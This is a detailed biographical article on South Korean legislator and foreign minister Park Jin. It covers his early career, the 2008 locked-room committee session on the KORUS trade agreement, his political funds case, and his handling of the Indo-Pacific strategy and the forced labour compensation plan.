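# Park Jin: South Korean Legislator and Foreign Minister

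## Education and early posts, 1977 to 2002

Park Jin, born in Seoul on 16 September 1956, is a South Korean politician who served four terms in parliament and was foreign minister from May 2022 to January 2024. He was first elected at 45. By then he had been a diplomat for a few months, a naval officer, a lecturer in the north of England and a presidential aide.

South Korean voters directly elect a president for a single five-year term, and the president picks the ministers. The parliament, called the National Assembly, has one chamber, whose members serve four-year terms. The president is not a member of the Assembly and does not need majority support there to stay in office. This is much like the American system, but a member of the Assembly may become a minister and keep the seat, which the American constitution forbids. Park was in the legislature and the cabinet at once for twenty months.

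Park has belonged to one conservative party throughout, but it has changed its name four times since he joined it as the Grand National Party (Hannara in Korean). It became the Saenuri Party, as HuffPost noted in a short biography of him, then the Liberty Korea Party, and then for some months in 2020 the United Future Party. It has been the People Power Party since later that year.

### From law school to Oxford

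Park gave his own account of why he chose diplomacy in an interview as minister. According to Choi (2023), in *S. Korea's Foreign Minister Park Jin reaffirms confidence in Indo-Pacific strategy*, Park had meant to become a doctor like his father. His father, who read English-language newspapers every day, one day handed him a report on President Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, with the words "US-China detente" underlined. Park looked up "detente", which means an easing of tension between rival states, and decided that this was "real diplomacy" and that he would do it for a living.

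Park told this story some fifty years after the event, and he told it to The Korea Herald, the newspaper that had printed the original report, so it flattered the paper a little. Still, it fits what he did next. The news was also big enough to catch a fifteen-year-old South Korean's attention, because China had fought for the North in the Korean War and the United States for the South, and now their leaders were talking.

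After Gyeonggi High School, Park studied law at Seoul National University. Law was then an undergraduate subject in South Korea, and the degree alone did not make anyone a lawyer. Graduates who wanted to be judges or prosecutors took the judicial examination, as did Yoon Suk Yeol, who earned the same degree and later, as president, made Park a minister. Park took the foreign service examination instead and passed in August 1977, a month before he turned 21.

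South Korea was not a democracy when Park Jin joined the foreign ministry in November 1977. President Park Chung-hee had introduced a new constitution, known as Yushin, in 1972. According to Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, this began a period of tighter limits on political liberty and faster economic growth. Park Jin left the ministry in March 1978.

*Dr Jin Park*, a profile on the website of St Antony's College, his Oxford college, accurately describes him as starting his public career as "a young diplomat", but he held that job for only about four months. Choi reports that he quit the year after he joined and gives no reason. By leaving, he gave up the usual route to the top of a foreign ministry, which is to enter young and rise through postings. He returned to the ministry 44 years later as a politician chosen by the president.

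From 1980 to 1983, Park served in the navy as a lieutenant junior grade and held his first teaching job. He spent the time lecturing cadets at the naval academy in Jinhae, on the south coast, according to *Jin Park*, a biography on the website of the Wilson Center, the Washington research institute where he was later a fellow.

In 1983 he won a place in a government programme that paid for study abroad, and he spent most of the following decade outside Korea. He took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 1985. In 1987 and 1988 he held a fellowship at the University of Tokyo's Komaba campus from the Japan Foundation, a public body that promotes Japanese studies. He then moved to Britain, where he held a MacArthur Foundation fellowship at King's College London (1989–90) and lectured at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne until 1993. St Antony's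 lists his subjects at Newcastle as East Asian politics and international relations.

Park spent more of these years in Britain than in the United States, and his highest degree is an Oxford doctorate (D.Phil.) in politics from St Antony's, a graduate college that specialises in international relations and regional politics and history. The South Korean press calls him an "America expert", and Kum repeats the label in *Yoon Government Appoints Park Jin as Foreign Minister*, but it describes his later political work better than his training.

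Park Jin received that doctorate in 1993 or 1994. The reporter Park Si-soo (2015), in *Park Jin to lead Oxbridge Society*, and The Korea Times' *Who is Park Jin?* (2023) both give 1993, while Choi gives 1994. The two 1993 dates come from the same newspaper, so they may not be independent, and the college's profile gives no year. Months can pass at Oxford between the examiners' approval of a thesis and the graduation ceremony, so Park Jin may have satisfied the examiners in 1993 and graduated in 1994. This is a guess, but it would fit with his move from Newcastle to Seoul in 1993.

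None of these accounts gives the title of Park's doctoral thesis or describes its argument. The thesis would be the best evidence of how he thought about politics before he spoke for a president or a party. St Antony's has since given him an honorary fellowship to mark the college's 75th anniversary, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Oxford University Selects Former Foreign Minister Jin Park as Honorary Fellow*.

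### Kim Young-sam's office and after, 1993 to 2002

Park returned to South Korea to work for President Kim Young-sam, who took office in February 1993. Soon after the election, Paik noted in *South Korea Unification and the Democratic Challenge* that Kim was the first civilian to hold power in 32 years. Kim was also hard to place politically. He had spent most of his career leading the opposition to military-backed governments, but in January 1990 he joined forces with one of them, President Roh Tae-woo's, which infuriated some of his old supporters. Park's work for Kim is enough to explain why he later joined the Grand National Party, the successor to the party that alliance created.

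Park's first post, from 1993 to 1996, was presidential secretary for press affairs. He dealt with the overseas press, a narrower job than the English title suggests. He worked on how the president came across to foreigners, and sometimes put the president's words into English. In the presidential office, a "secretary" ranked below the "senior secretaries" who ran each field. Policy on North Korea, for example, belonged to Chung Chong Wook, whom CSIS's *Living History with Ambassador Chung Chong Wook* identifies as senior secretary for national security and foreign policy in 1993 and 1994.

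Park's best-known work as an interpreter was for a conversation between Kim and Nixon, whose trip to China had supposedly started Park on his career. Choi writes that Park interpreted the conversation in April 1993 as Kim's press secretary, but a published list of Park's posts gives May as the start of that job.

Both dates are open to doubt. Elsewhere, Choi's article wrongly states that Nixon was impeached; he resigned before the House of Representatives could vote. The list keeps Park in the presidential office until March 1998, although Kim's term ended in February, so its dates may reflect paperwork rather than when he actually worked there. If so, Park could have been interpreting for the president in April, before his formal appointment in May. This seems the most likely explanation, but a one-month error in memory after thirty years would explain the mismatch just as well.

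Park was not the only person who interpreted for Kim. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (2026), a file of declassified American memoranda, covers telephone calls between Kim and President Bill Clinton in Park's first year and a half in the job. For four of the calls, between December 1993 and October 1994, the memoranda list Tong Kim, a US State Department interpreter. They list nobody on the South Korean end except the president, so they cannot show whether Park was listening or had drafted anything. They do show how much of each call the two presidents spent discussing what to tell reporters.

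Kim and Clinton spoke by phone on 7 December 1993, as the Uruguay Round of world trade talks neared its end. The United States wanted South Korea to open its market to foreign rice. Kim told Clinton that Seoul had that day seen the largest demonstration since civilian government began, and he asked for a five-year delay before any imports. Clinton would not agree to five years, because Japan would want the same, but he offered to discuss the matter with his trade officials if Kim improved his offer on financial services. Neither man could defend such a swap in public while it was still being negotiated.

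The two presidents then discussed what to tell the press. Kim said that "all the journalists here know I am talking to you", though not about what. He proposed naming the topics but keeping the details secret. Clinton preferred to say only that negotiations were going on, without mentioning rice. Kim ended by saying he would mention the Uruguay Round but not disclose what they had discussed. Someone on his staff then had to face reporters who knew about the call, had just watched the demonstration, and could easily guess that the presidents had talked about rice.

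In October 1994, American and North Korean negotiators in Geneva were close to a deal under which the North would freeze and later dismantle its nuclear facilities in return for light-water reactors and better relations with Washington. South Korea was not part of the talks. A New York Times article had just exposed differences between Seoul and Washington, and in the call of 14 October Clinton asked that they settle such differences privately in future. Kim called the situation the most important crisis of his presidency. He said he could live with the fifth of the public who always opposed him, but conservatives, the middle class and pro-American intellectuals had now turned on him as well.

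His remedy was mainly to change who would speak and when. Kim had planned to announce the deal himself, as the result of an understanding with Clinton. He dropped this plan, asked Clinton to hold the first press conference, and said that his foreign minister and then his unification minister would give interviews before he spoke at a time of his choosing. He also told Clinton that he had used a CNN interview to signal his own openness to a summit to Kim Jong-il, the North's new leader.

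The memoranda do not record who arranged that interview, so it would be wrong to credit Park with it. But he handled foreign media, and this was the kind of work that job involved under Kim. Park had left the foreign ministry at 21. While his former colleagues were learning diplomacy in embassies, he was learning it by helping a government explain itself, often with many of the facts withheld.

In July 1996 Park became secretary for political affairs, a post he held until the end of Kim Young-sam's presidency. The political staff of a South Korean president handle relations with the parties and the National Assembly, so Park went from dealing with foreign reporters to dealing with domestic politicians. The job also gave him his first sustained contact with the Assembly, which he would later join. In late 1997 a currency crisis forced the government to borrow from the International Monetary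 Fund, and that December the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung won the presidential election. Accounts of Park's life give little more than his title and dates for this post, so it is unclear what he did in those months or whether anyone took his advice.

After leaving government at 41, he returned to the law. He took a master's degree at New York University School of Law and joined the New York bar. The Wilson Center dates his bar membership from 2001 but gives no year for the degree. Lawyers trained in countries like South Korea generally need an American law degree to sit the New York bar examination, so he had probably finished at NYU by then. From March 1999 to February 2002 he was a research professor at the Institute of East and West Studies of Yonsei University, a private university in Seoul. His NYU studies must have either fallen in the year between the presidential office and Yonsei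 or overlapped with the Yonsei post. Six months after leaving Yonsei, he won a by-election in Jongno, the district of central Seoul where he was born.

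## Elections and the chairmanship of the foreign affairs committee

Park stood for the National Assembly five times, always in Seoul, and lost only the last time.

| Year | Election | Constituency | Party | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | By-election | Jongno | Grand National Party | 20,300 | 50.30% | Won |
| 2004 | General | Jongno | Grand National Party | 37,431 | 42.81% | Won |
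| 2008 | General | Jongno | Grand National Party | 34,113 | 48.43% | Won |
| 2020 | General | Gangnam B | United Future Party | 51,762 | 50.94% | Won |
| 2024 | General | Seodaemun B | People Power Party | 42,059 | 42.37% | Lost (second) |

The candidate with the most votes wins a South Korean constituency, without a second round, so Park could win a seat in 2004 and lose one in 2024 with almost the same share of the vote. Three of his four terms were for Jongno, and the first covered only the last 22 months of a term that someone else had begun. In his fourth term he represented Gangnam B, in southern Seoul, which he took from Jeon Hyun-hee of the Democratic Party. He still held that seat in 2022, when the Assembly recommended his dismissal as minister, as Asia Business Daily reported.

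Park did not stand in 2012, and Chung Sye-kyun, a former leader of the main opposition party, won Jongno. Park was then out of parliament for eight years. He held an endowed chair at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in Seoul from 2013 to 2020 and became a fellow of the Wilson Center in 2014. He also led the Korea-Britain Society until 2017 and the Korea-America Association for the next three years. In September 2013 Queen Elizabeth II made him an honorary CBE, a rank in a British order of chivalry. St Antony's College says the honour was for his contributions to relations between Britain and South Korea.

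### How a treaty passes the Assembly

From August 2008 to August 2010, Park chaired the Assembly's Foreign Affairs, Trade and Unification Committee. The biggest matter before it was the KORUS FTA, a free trade agreement that South Korea and the United States had signed in June 2007 and South Korea's largest to date. Carmakers and electronics firms expected to gain from it, while farmers expected to lose.

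South Korea's president makes treaties, but the constitution requires the Assembly's consent to those that put a heavy financial burden on the state or call for legislation. The government requests this consent by sending the Assembly a motion. The chair of the relevant committee puts the motion on the agenda at a committee session, and the committee sends it to a subcommittee for detailed review. If the whole committee then approves the motion, it goes to the full Assembly for the final vote.

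Members of the Assembly rewrite ordinary bills at the committee stage. The Assembly rarely passes a government bill unchanged, according to *법률안의 국회심의* (2026), a chapter of the Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook on lawmaking. Members cannot rewrite a treaty this way because another country has signed the same text, so opponents of the KORUS FTA concentrated on its timing and on what the government would do for farmers.

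A committee chair sets the agenda and can call in guards to keep order or bar members who disrupt a meeting. The chair can also ask for objections to an item and, if there are none, declare it passed without counting votes. But the chair cannot stop the Speaker of the Assembly from setting the committee a deadline and then taking the matter straight to the plenary.

*Labor party hogties FTA debate* (Kim Min-hee, 2008) reported in February 2008 that members of the Democratic Labor Party, a small left-wing party that was sure to be outvoted, had kept the committee's previous chairman, Kim Won-wung, out of its room to stop him from opening a session on the KORUS FTA. The Grand National Party (GNP) had wanted the matter settled before its president-elect, Lee Myung-bak, took office later that month. Park was then running the foreign affairs side of Lee's transition team, and six months later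 he was chairman of the committee.

### The locked room, December 2008

The GNP held 172 of the Assembly's 299 seats in December 2008, and the Democratic Party, the main opposition, held 82. The GNP also had 17 of the foreign affairs committee's 27 members, according to Kang's *Seoul Hot Over FTA but Washington Cool*, so Park could expect to win any vote he managed to hold.

On 13 December the GNP passed the budget without the Democrats' consent, and two days later the Democrats began to boycott all committees. A leaked American cable, US Embassy Seoul's *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY CONFLICT LIKELY TO CONTINUE* (2009), gives the fullest account of what followed. Kang's *Assembly in FTA Conflict* reported that on 16 December Park used his power to bar disruptive members, and that opposition members could not attend the session on 18 December. One of the GNP members involved told the embassy that they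 had occupied the committee room the night before the session. CBS News' *S. Korean Lawmakers Brawl Over U.S. Trade* reported that they locked themselves in on the day of the session.

Park opened the session at two in the afternoon on 18 December, with guards outside the doors and furniture piled up behind them. Opposition members and their aides broke through the wooden doors with a sledgehammer and an electric saw but then met the furniture, while guards sprayed them with fire extinguishers. The session lasted two minutes, according to the embassy. The embassy's cable wrongly reports that the motion then went to the plenary. Kang and CBS News both report that the GNP members sent it to a subcommittee.

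Kang gives the committee 27 members, but the embassy and the reporter Park Si-soo, in *Constitutional Court nods disputed Korea-US FTA bill*, give it 29. Kang, CBS News and the embassy all report that ten GNP members attended, while Park Si-soo later reported eleven. Ten is the better figure because the embassy names all ten. The difference probably did not matter, because the embassy understood that a quarter of the committee, or seven or eight people, was enough to send a bill forward.

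Park gave different explanations in public and in private. He told reporters that "unprecedented violence" had made it hard for members to discuss the motion, so he had to decide quickly. He told American diplomats that he had taken the room as a precaution and had meant to invite opposition members in to talk, but that the crowd and the fighting had made it too dangerous to open the doors.

Neither explanation fits the order of events very well. Two days before the session, Park had used his power to bar members, and the sledgehammer appeared after his colleagues had barricaded the doors. Still, he had good reason to expect an attempt to stop the meeting. Opponents had physically blocked his predecessor in February, and a week before the session Democratic Labor Party members had done the same to another committee over a tax bill.

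He told the diplomats that he was most annoyed with the Liberty Forward Party, a small conservative party whose members had said they would join the vote and then pulled out. Their presence would have made the session look less like the work of one party. The Liberty Forward spokeswoman publicly asked the GNP to apologise, cancel the decision and finish the measures to protect farmers before any vote.

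The Democrats also wanted those measures first. They called the session illegal and saw no reason to hurry, since the agreement could take effect only after both countries' legislatures approved it. The GNP argued that a vote in Seoul would encourage the US Congress to follow. Supporters also feared that Barack Obama, who had won the American presidential election the month before, would ask to renegotiate, and hoped early approval would make this harder.

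Some people in Park's own party doubted that Washington would respond. Chung Mong-joon, a senior GNP member of the committee, had returned from Washington in early December and reported that Americans were preoccupied with the financial crisis and two wars. He recommended more talks with them instead of repeating South Korea's position. The embassy nevertheless lists him among the members who sat behind the barricade with Park. Tong Kim, who had interpreted President Clinton's calls to Kim Young-sam and was now a visiting scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Kang that he knew of nobody in Congress calling for ratification.

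Others in the party objected to Park's methods. GNP sources told the embassy that Hong Joon-pyo, the party's floor leader, had advised him to take up less controversial bills first, and that Park had ignored the advice, although Hong later backed him. Some GNP committee members resented being left out of a vote on a motion that their party had not fully agreed on. The Speaker, Kim Hyong-o, who also came from the GNP, supported the trade agreement but said he did not understand why the party had acted alone. He announced an investigation into the violence.

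Kang wrote that people who knew Park as gentle and reasonable found his part in the affair hard to believe, and cited unnamed analysts who suspected that President Lee had pressured him. Lee may have done so, since he was keen on the agreement and Park had worked for him. But if Hong did tell Park to wait, Park was not simply following his party's orders, and he probably chose the timing largely himself.

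The GNP had wanted the agreement passed by the end of the year, and the lockout made this less likely. The Democrats occupied the Speaker's office and then the main chamber, where some chained themselves to the chair from which the Speaker must announce votes. They were also protesting the GNP's plan to pass 85 bills at once, so Park was only partly to blame. On 3 January 2009 guards tried to remove them by force. The embassy reported that one member and about 20 aides and guards were injured, while JURIST's *South Korea minority party files suit against ruling party after quashed protest* (2009) reported dozens of injuries. Three days later the parties agreed that the Democrats would leave and the GNP would postpone the most disputed measures, including the KORUS FTA.

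### Committee approval, a court ruling and a final vote

Park got the agreement through his committee on 22 April 2009. The Associated Press (2009) reported that he asked whether anyone opposed it, as opposition members crowded round him and both sides shoved, and then declared it approved without a vote. Opposition members said they had objected, which would normally oblige a chair to hold a vote. The Democrats called the approval invalid. A senior Assembly official, speaking anonymously, thought it would probably stand, because earlier committees had often passed bills this way and nobody had ever overturned one.

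The approval had no immediate use. Hong said the GNP would not seek a plenary vote in that session and would first wait for the outcome of a possible summit with the United States in June. Park had therefore prepared for a vote that his party's floor leader did not yet want, using a procedure that his opponents were bound to challenge.

The Americans did ask for changes, and in December 2010 the two governments agreed on new terms for cars. According to the US Trade Representative's summary, reprinted by Kim Seong-hwi (2010), in *[전문]한미 FTA 자동차 협정*, each American carmaker could now sell 25,000 cars in South Korea built to American safety standards, almost four times the number in the 2007 text. Committee approval in Seoul had not prevented a renegotiation. A plenary vote in early 2009 probably would not have prevented it either, because Obama's difficulty was with Congress, which had its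 own objections on cars and beef.

Seven Democratic members had meanwhile challenged the lockout in the Constitutional Court, in case 2008Hun-Ra7, arguing that Park had infringed their voting rights by denying them access to the room. They filed a competence dispute, in which one state body asks the court to decide whether another has interfered with its constitutional powers. In 1995 the court had dismissed such a claim by a single member against the head of the Assembly, because the statute listed only the Assembly itself as a possible party, but it later began to accept members' claims.

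The court ruled on 28 December 2010. Park Si-soo reported that most of the judges found that the committee had violated due process, but that the court refused by six to three to annul the committee's actions. Park Jin's power to keep order had evidently not entitled him to hold the session as he did. The motion remained valid, and the judges left the Assembly to decide what to do with it.

A decision from the previous month shows how little such a finding required of the Assembly. In the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Inaction of the Speaker of National Assembly* (2010), opposition members complained that the Speaker had done nothing after the court found that the passage of two media laws in 2009 had breached their rights. Four judges held that the finding only required the Speaker to respect it and not repeat the conduct, and that he had no duty to undo the act unless the court had annulled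 the act itself. Four others thought he had to repair the breach. The ninth agreed that he had this duty but thought the legislature should choose how to meet it, and voted to deny the claim, so the members lost.

The revised agreement came back to the foreign affairs committee in 2011, although Park had declared the original approved in 2009. The chairman by then was Nam Kyung-pil, who had been in the locked room with Park. This time the opposition occupied the committee room to prevent a vote, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anti-FTA fight starts to get unruly*.

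On 22 November 2011 the GNP bypassed the committee. Hong (2011), in *한나라당, 한미FTA 비준동의안 날치기 ‘폭거’*, a report in a trade-union newspaper that was fiercely against the agreement, writes that the Speaker, Park Hee-tae, called in the guards at 3:05 and gave the committee until four o'clock to finish its review. The plenary approved the agreement at 4:29, within a few minutes of opening, by 151 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. Most opposition members were absent, and one who was present set off a tear gas canister near the Speaker's podium, as ABC News' *South Korea Tearfully Ratifies Free-Trade Pact With the U.S* recounts. The US Congress had approved the agreement the month before, although the GNP had argued in 2008 that Seoul should go first to bring Washington along.

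### The laws credited to him

St Antony's College credits Park with leading the passage of the trade agreements with the United States (KORUS FTA) and the European Union, and of the North Korean Human Rights Act, as committee chairman from 2008 to 2010. The Assembly passed none of the three while he was chairman.

Park's weakest claim is to the European trade agreement, which he cannot have steered through the committee as chairman. The government submitted it to the Assembly in October 2010, two months after he had left the chair, and the committee approved it by 17 votes to 2, with six abstentions, on 28 April 2011, according to Xinhua's *S Korea's parliamentary committee passes trade pact with EU* (2011). Park was still a member of the Assembly and may have helped in some other way.

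Park's committee passed the human rights bill on 11 February 2010. It would have required the government to set up a body to monitor human rights in North Korea and to give more support to private groups working on the problem. Kang reported in *Assembly Panel Passes Bill on North Korean Human Rights* that the GNP and the Liberty Forward Party voted for it and the Democrats opposed it. The Democrats agreed that conditions in the North were "deplorable" but thought the bill would damage relations between the two Koreas.

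The bill still needed approval from the Assembly's judiciary committee, and it never became law. Unfinished bills lapse when an Assembly's term ends, and that Assembly's term ended in May 2012. A North Korean human rights act did pass in March 2016, when Park was a professor. Naharnet's *S. Korea Passes Bill on N. Korean Human Rights* traces the effort back to a first proposal in 2005, three years before he became chairman, and describes an act that funds activist groups and creates an archive of abuses. These aims are close to those of the 2010 bill, so Park's committee did some of the groundwork. But the politics had changed by 2016. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon that January and launched a long-range rocket in February, and fewer South Koreans still expected much from dialogue.

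Park got the human rights bill and the first version of the KORUS FTA through his committee. He did more and took more risks for the trade agreement than for the other two, but his efforts did not bring it into force any sooner.

### The political funds case

The Supreme Court ended a criminal case against Park on 27 January 2011, leaving him with a fine of 800,000 won (about $700) for receiving illegal political funds (Park Si-soo, 2011, *Gangwon governor stripped of post*). Assembly members fined one million won or more for this offence lose their seats, so Park kept his.

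Payments to politicians by Park Yeon-cha, a shoe manufacturer, led to a large investigation in 2009. Prosecutors charged Park Jin with taking $20,000 from him in March 2008, and a further 10 million won through an account in another person's name. In December 2009 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Park Jin on both charges and fined him three million won, which would have cost him his seat and barred him from standing again for five years. He denied the charges and appealed at once. Park Si-soo, in *Foreign Affairs Panel Chief Guilty of Graft*, called the offence bribery, but prosecutors had charged Park Jin under the law on political donations.

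The reduction to 800,000 won almost certainly came from the appeal court, because South Korea's Supreme Court reviews points of law and does not normally set a new sentence. The reduction left the conviction in place but saved Park's career in the Assembly. He remained chairman while the appeal was pending, and the committee voted on the human rights bill only weeks after the trial verdict.

On the day Park kept his post, two opposition politicians, Gangwon Province governor Lee Kwang-jae and Assembly member Suh Gap-won, lost theirs over money from the same businessman. The Democrats called Lee's prosecution part of a crackdown on the government's opponents. Their spokesperson that day was Jeon Hyun-hee, from whom Park took the Gangnam B seat nine years later.

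## Running the foreign ministry, May 2022 to January 2024

Park had been back in the National Assembly for less than two years when he joined the presidential campaign of Yoon Suk Yeol, a former chief prosecutor who had never held elected office. He chaired the campaign's Global Vision Committee and helped shape its foreign policy. Yoon won narrowly in March 2022. The next month he sent Park to Washington for eight days to lead a delegation that, according to The Korea Times, sought to coordinate foreign and security policy with American officials and congressional leaders. The delegation could discuss policy but could not sign agreements because Yoon was not yet president.

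Park came home on 11 April with Covid-19 and was still in quarantine when Yoon nominated him as foreign minister two days later. Kum reports that Yoon justified the choice partly by citing a one-on-one meeting in 2008 with Joe Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, as evidence of Park's standing as a "strategic diplomat". A single meeting is weak evidence of diplomatic skill, but it was useful to mention because Biden was now president.

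Park said that day that "diplomacy is solely about national interest" and that he would keep party interests out of it (Lee Ji-eun, *Foreign Minister Nominee Park Jin*). This would be hard for a sitting member of one party to do while the other party held a majority in the Assembly.

Park took office on 12 May 2022. A South Korean foreign minister runs the ministry and negotiates with other governments, but the president decides policy, advised by his own security staff. Kim Sung-han led that staff for most of President Yoon's first year, and Cho Tae-yong succeeded him. Much of what the press credits or blames Park for was at least partly their work.

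### The Indo-Pacific Strategy

South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, and in 2022 it sold more to China than to any other country. Washington had published a strategy for the "Indo-Pacific" that February, and Beijing regarded the concept as a way of containing China. Yoon's predecessor, Moon Jae-in, had mostly avoided the term and pursued a separate policy towards South-East Asia and India. Yoon's government could have continued this approach or endorsed the American strategy, but it chose to write its own.

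Yoon himself announced the outline of the Indo-Pacific strategy at a summit with South-East Asian leaders on 11 November 2022, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces his remarks in *Introducing the Indo-Pacific Strategy*. The full document followed on 28 December. Nam's *Seoul seeks cautious balance in US, China ties via Indo-Pacific strategy* (2022) reports that Kim Sung-han presented it to the press at the presidential office. Park presented it to foreign diplomats at the ministry.

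The strategy sets out three visions (freedom, peace and prosperity), three principles (inclusiveness, trust and reciprocity) and nine core tasks. It covers an area from North America across Asia and Oceania to the African countries on the Indian Ocean. Its main new aim was for South Korea to look beyond the Korean peninsula. But Park later told Choi that the strategy starts with tighter curbs on North Korea's nuclear programme, with help from the United States, Japan and other like-minded countries.

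The strategy calls China a "key partner" and says that the strategy "neither targets nor excludes any specific nation". But the next sentence offers cooperation to every partner "aligned with our vision and principles". Pacific Forum, which publishes policy briefs on the region, called this "conditional inclusivity", because China falls short of several values the document lists. That seems a fair reading, since the second sentence qualifies the first.

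Park used the same sentence about aligned partners in front of some 50 diplomats, including the Chinese ambassador, Xing Haiming, according to Daum's *Korea's Indo-Pacific strategy will not isolate, exclude any single country*. An official at his ministry said the government had been in close touch with China while drafting the strategy. This may have helped soften China's response. The United States, Australia and Canada welcomed the strategy, while China said only that countries should work together "against exclusive coteries", a reply that Radio Free Asia's *US, Australia, Canada voice support for South Korea's Indo-Pacific Strategy* (2022) called measured.

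The sharper criticism was that the document committed South Korea to little. A foreign policy expert quoted in Seong Hyeon Choi's *Seoul's Indo-Pacific strategy aims to strike balance amid US-China rivalry* called the document "dull" and said it lacked detail on how to reach its goals. The expert had a point, because ten months after the launch Park was still saying that he might publish a "blueprint for effectively implementing" it that December.

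In an article based on an interview with Park, Choi calls him the strategy's "chief architect" but does not say who wrote or finalized the text. Park had worked on Yoon's foreign policy since the campaign, and his ministry published the document and explained it to other governments, so he surely had a large part in it. But the president announced the strategy, the president's security adviser launched it, and Park told the diplomats that they could think of it as a "Yoon Suk-yeol doctrine". A minister has reasons to give his president the credit, but the evidence that Park was the strategy's main spokesman is still stronger than the evidence that he was its main author.

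### The forced labour plan

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and during the Second World War Japanese companies forced many Koreans to work for them. In October and November 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two of those companies, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate 15 victims. Japan maintains that a 1965 agreement, under which it gave South Korea grants and loans, settled all such claims. The companies refused to pay, and relations between the two governments worsened sharply.

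When Park became minister, the plaintiffs were asking the courts to seize and sell the companies' property in South Korea. The government could not overrule the Supreme Court. It could let the cases proceed and expect Japan to retaliate, try to persuade the companies to pay into a joint fund, or find the money without them. The talks with Tokyo stalled over the joint fund. At a public hearing in January 2023, a ministry official argued for payment by a third party, saying that the victims had waited more than four years with no progress. The Asia Business Daily's *Government "Compensation for Forced Labor through Third Party"... Victims' Side 'Opposition'* reports that she also promised to visit the plaintiffs and seek their consent.

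Park announced the plan on 6 March 2023. A foundation under South Korea's interior ministry would pay each plaintiff the sum the court had awarded, plus interest for the delay. South Korean companies, mainly those that had benefited from the 1965 funds, would donate the money. The steelmaker POSCO gave the first 4 billion won (about $3 million). The plan did not require any Japanese company to pay or apologize.

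Reporters suggested to Park that the compensation plan was half-baked. He replied that the glass was "more than half full" and that he expected Japan's "sincere response" to fill it further, meaning voluntary contributions from Japanese companies. DW's *S. Korea announces fund to compensate forced labor victims* adds that he called the plan the "last opportunity". Many of the victims were in their nineties, so he was right that little time was left.

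Yang Geum-deok, a 94-year-old forced labor victim who objected to the plan, wanted an apology first. She said she would not take money from anyone but the responsible company even if she "starves to death", according to The Korea Times' *Forced labor victims reject gov't's compensation plan* (2023). Lim Jae-sung, a lawyer for several victims, called the plan "a complete victory by Japan". Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the Democratic Party, compared it to a Korean king's surrender to the Qing emperor in the seventeenth century.

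Park's ministry conducted the talks with Japan and, according to the government, held in-depth discussions with 13 of the 15 victims or their families. Dropping the demand for Japanese money was probably too large a concession for a minister to make alone, and Choi describes the plan as Yoon's proposal. Tokyo welcomed the plan, and by May the two countries' leaders had resumed visits to each other after a gap of twelve years. In August Yoon met Biden and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the three made their first joint security pledge.

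Ten of the 15 plaintiffs had accepted the foundation's payment by April 2023 and 11 by July, when the foundation began a procedure to deposit the other four awards with the courts. Yang accepted on 23 October 2024, and a week later the foundation paid Lee Chun-sik, who was 104. That brought the total to 13, with two bereaved families still refusing. Lee's consent is open to doubt. His eldest son said that Lee was in hospital with delirium and could hardly communicate, and The Asia Business Daily's *Forced Labor Victim Lee Chunsik Accepts 'Third-Party Payment'* quotes the son asking who had signed.

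The 2018 rulings had encouraged other victims to sue. In December 2023, when a supporter of the victims counted about 70 pending suits against more than ten Japanese companies, the ministry said it would try to pay newly successful plaintiffs in the same way, according to Quartz. Seven of these plaintiffs accepted the money a year later. One, Lee Ja-sun, had worked in a factory of the Japanese company Fujikoshi in 1944, when she was in elementary school. She said the payment had eased her burden somewhat but that "originally, Fujikoshi should have paid", according to The Asia Business Daily's *7 Victims of Japanese Forced Mobilization Accept South Korea's 'Third-Party Compensation'*.

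Each new ruling adds to the foundation's costs. Its head estimated in June 2024 that it needed about 12 billion won in all, as Lim Jeong-won reported in *Korean, Japanese companies need to donate more* (2024). By April 2025 POSCO had given 6 billion won, and two South Korean business associations had just added 3 billion to keep the foundation from running out of money, according to Jiji Press' *S. Korea Industry Groups Donate 3 B. Won for Wartime Labor Payments*. The Supreme Court has since ruled against Nippon Steel in December 2025, the builder Kumagai Gumi in January 2026 and Nippon Steel again in August 2026, awarding 80 to 100 million won each time. The plaintiffs in the December case said about 50 similar suits remained. Fifty awards of that size would cost 4 to 5 billion won before interest, and more if some of the suits have several plaintiffs.

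The plan has outlasted the government that made it. Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, and Jiji Press' *S. Korea's Top Court Finalizes Compensation Order for Nippon Steel* (2025) reported that his administration was expected to keep to the scheme. Slow News quotes Lee's reply to a Japanese newspaper that asked about his earlier attacks: "as an opposition party, there was a need to fight". Japan's foreign ministry now cites the South Korean scheme as the proper response whenever there is a new ruling. Park could fairly call the plan a success, since his fiercest critic inherited it and did not scrap it.

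His prediction about the glass has proved much less accurate. In August 2026 Nippon Steel was still refusing to comply with the rulings against it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court orders Nippon Steel to pay another forced labor* (2026). The plan had removed most of the pressure on Japanese companies to contribute, because the plaintiffs could now get their money elsewhere. There seems to have been little reason to expect companies to contribute out of goodwill when they had not complied with a court order, so Park may have made the prediction publicly because he needed Tokyo to hear it.

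### Talks with China

Park flew to Qingdao, on China's east coast, in August 2022 for talks with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. The two had met once before, but NK News noted that no senior South Korean official had visited China since Yoon's inauguration. Their governments disagreed over THAAD, an American anti-missile system that US forces had installed in South Korea in 2017 to defend against the North. China objects that the system's radar can see into Chinese territory, and had punished South Korean businesses over it. The two governments also disagreed over semiconductors, because Seoul had just agreed to join a preliminary meeting on chip supplies led by the United States.

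Park could not give way on either, because both involved the alliance with Washington, the centre of Yoon's foreign policy. He could only explain the decisions and try to stop them from damaging everything else.

The meeting lasted five hours. Park told Wang that joining the American chip talks served South Korea's own interests and "was not meant to exclude or target any specific country", according to The Korea Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022). Wang accused "certain countries" of turning trade into a weapon and urged South Korea to join China in resisting them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and ROK Agree to Jointly Keep Industrial and Supply Chains Stable* (2022). He also told Park that relations between China and South Korea, then thirty years old, should become more "independent", presumably of Washington.

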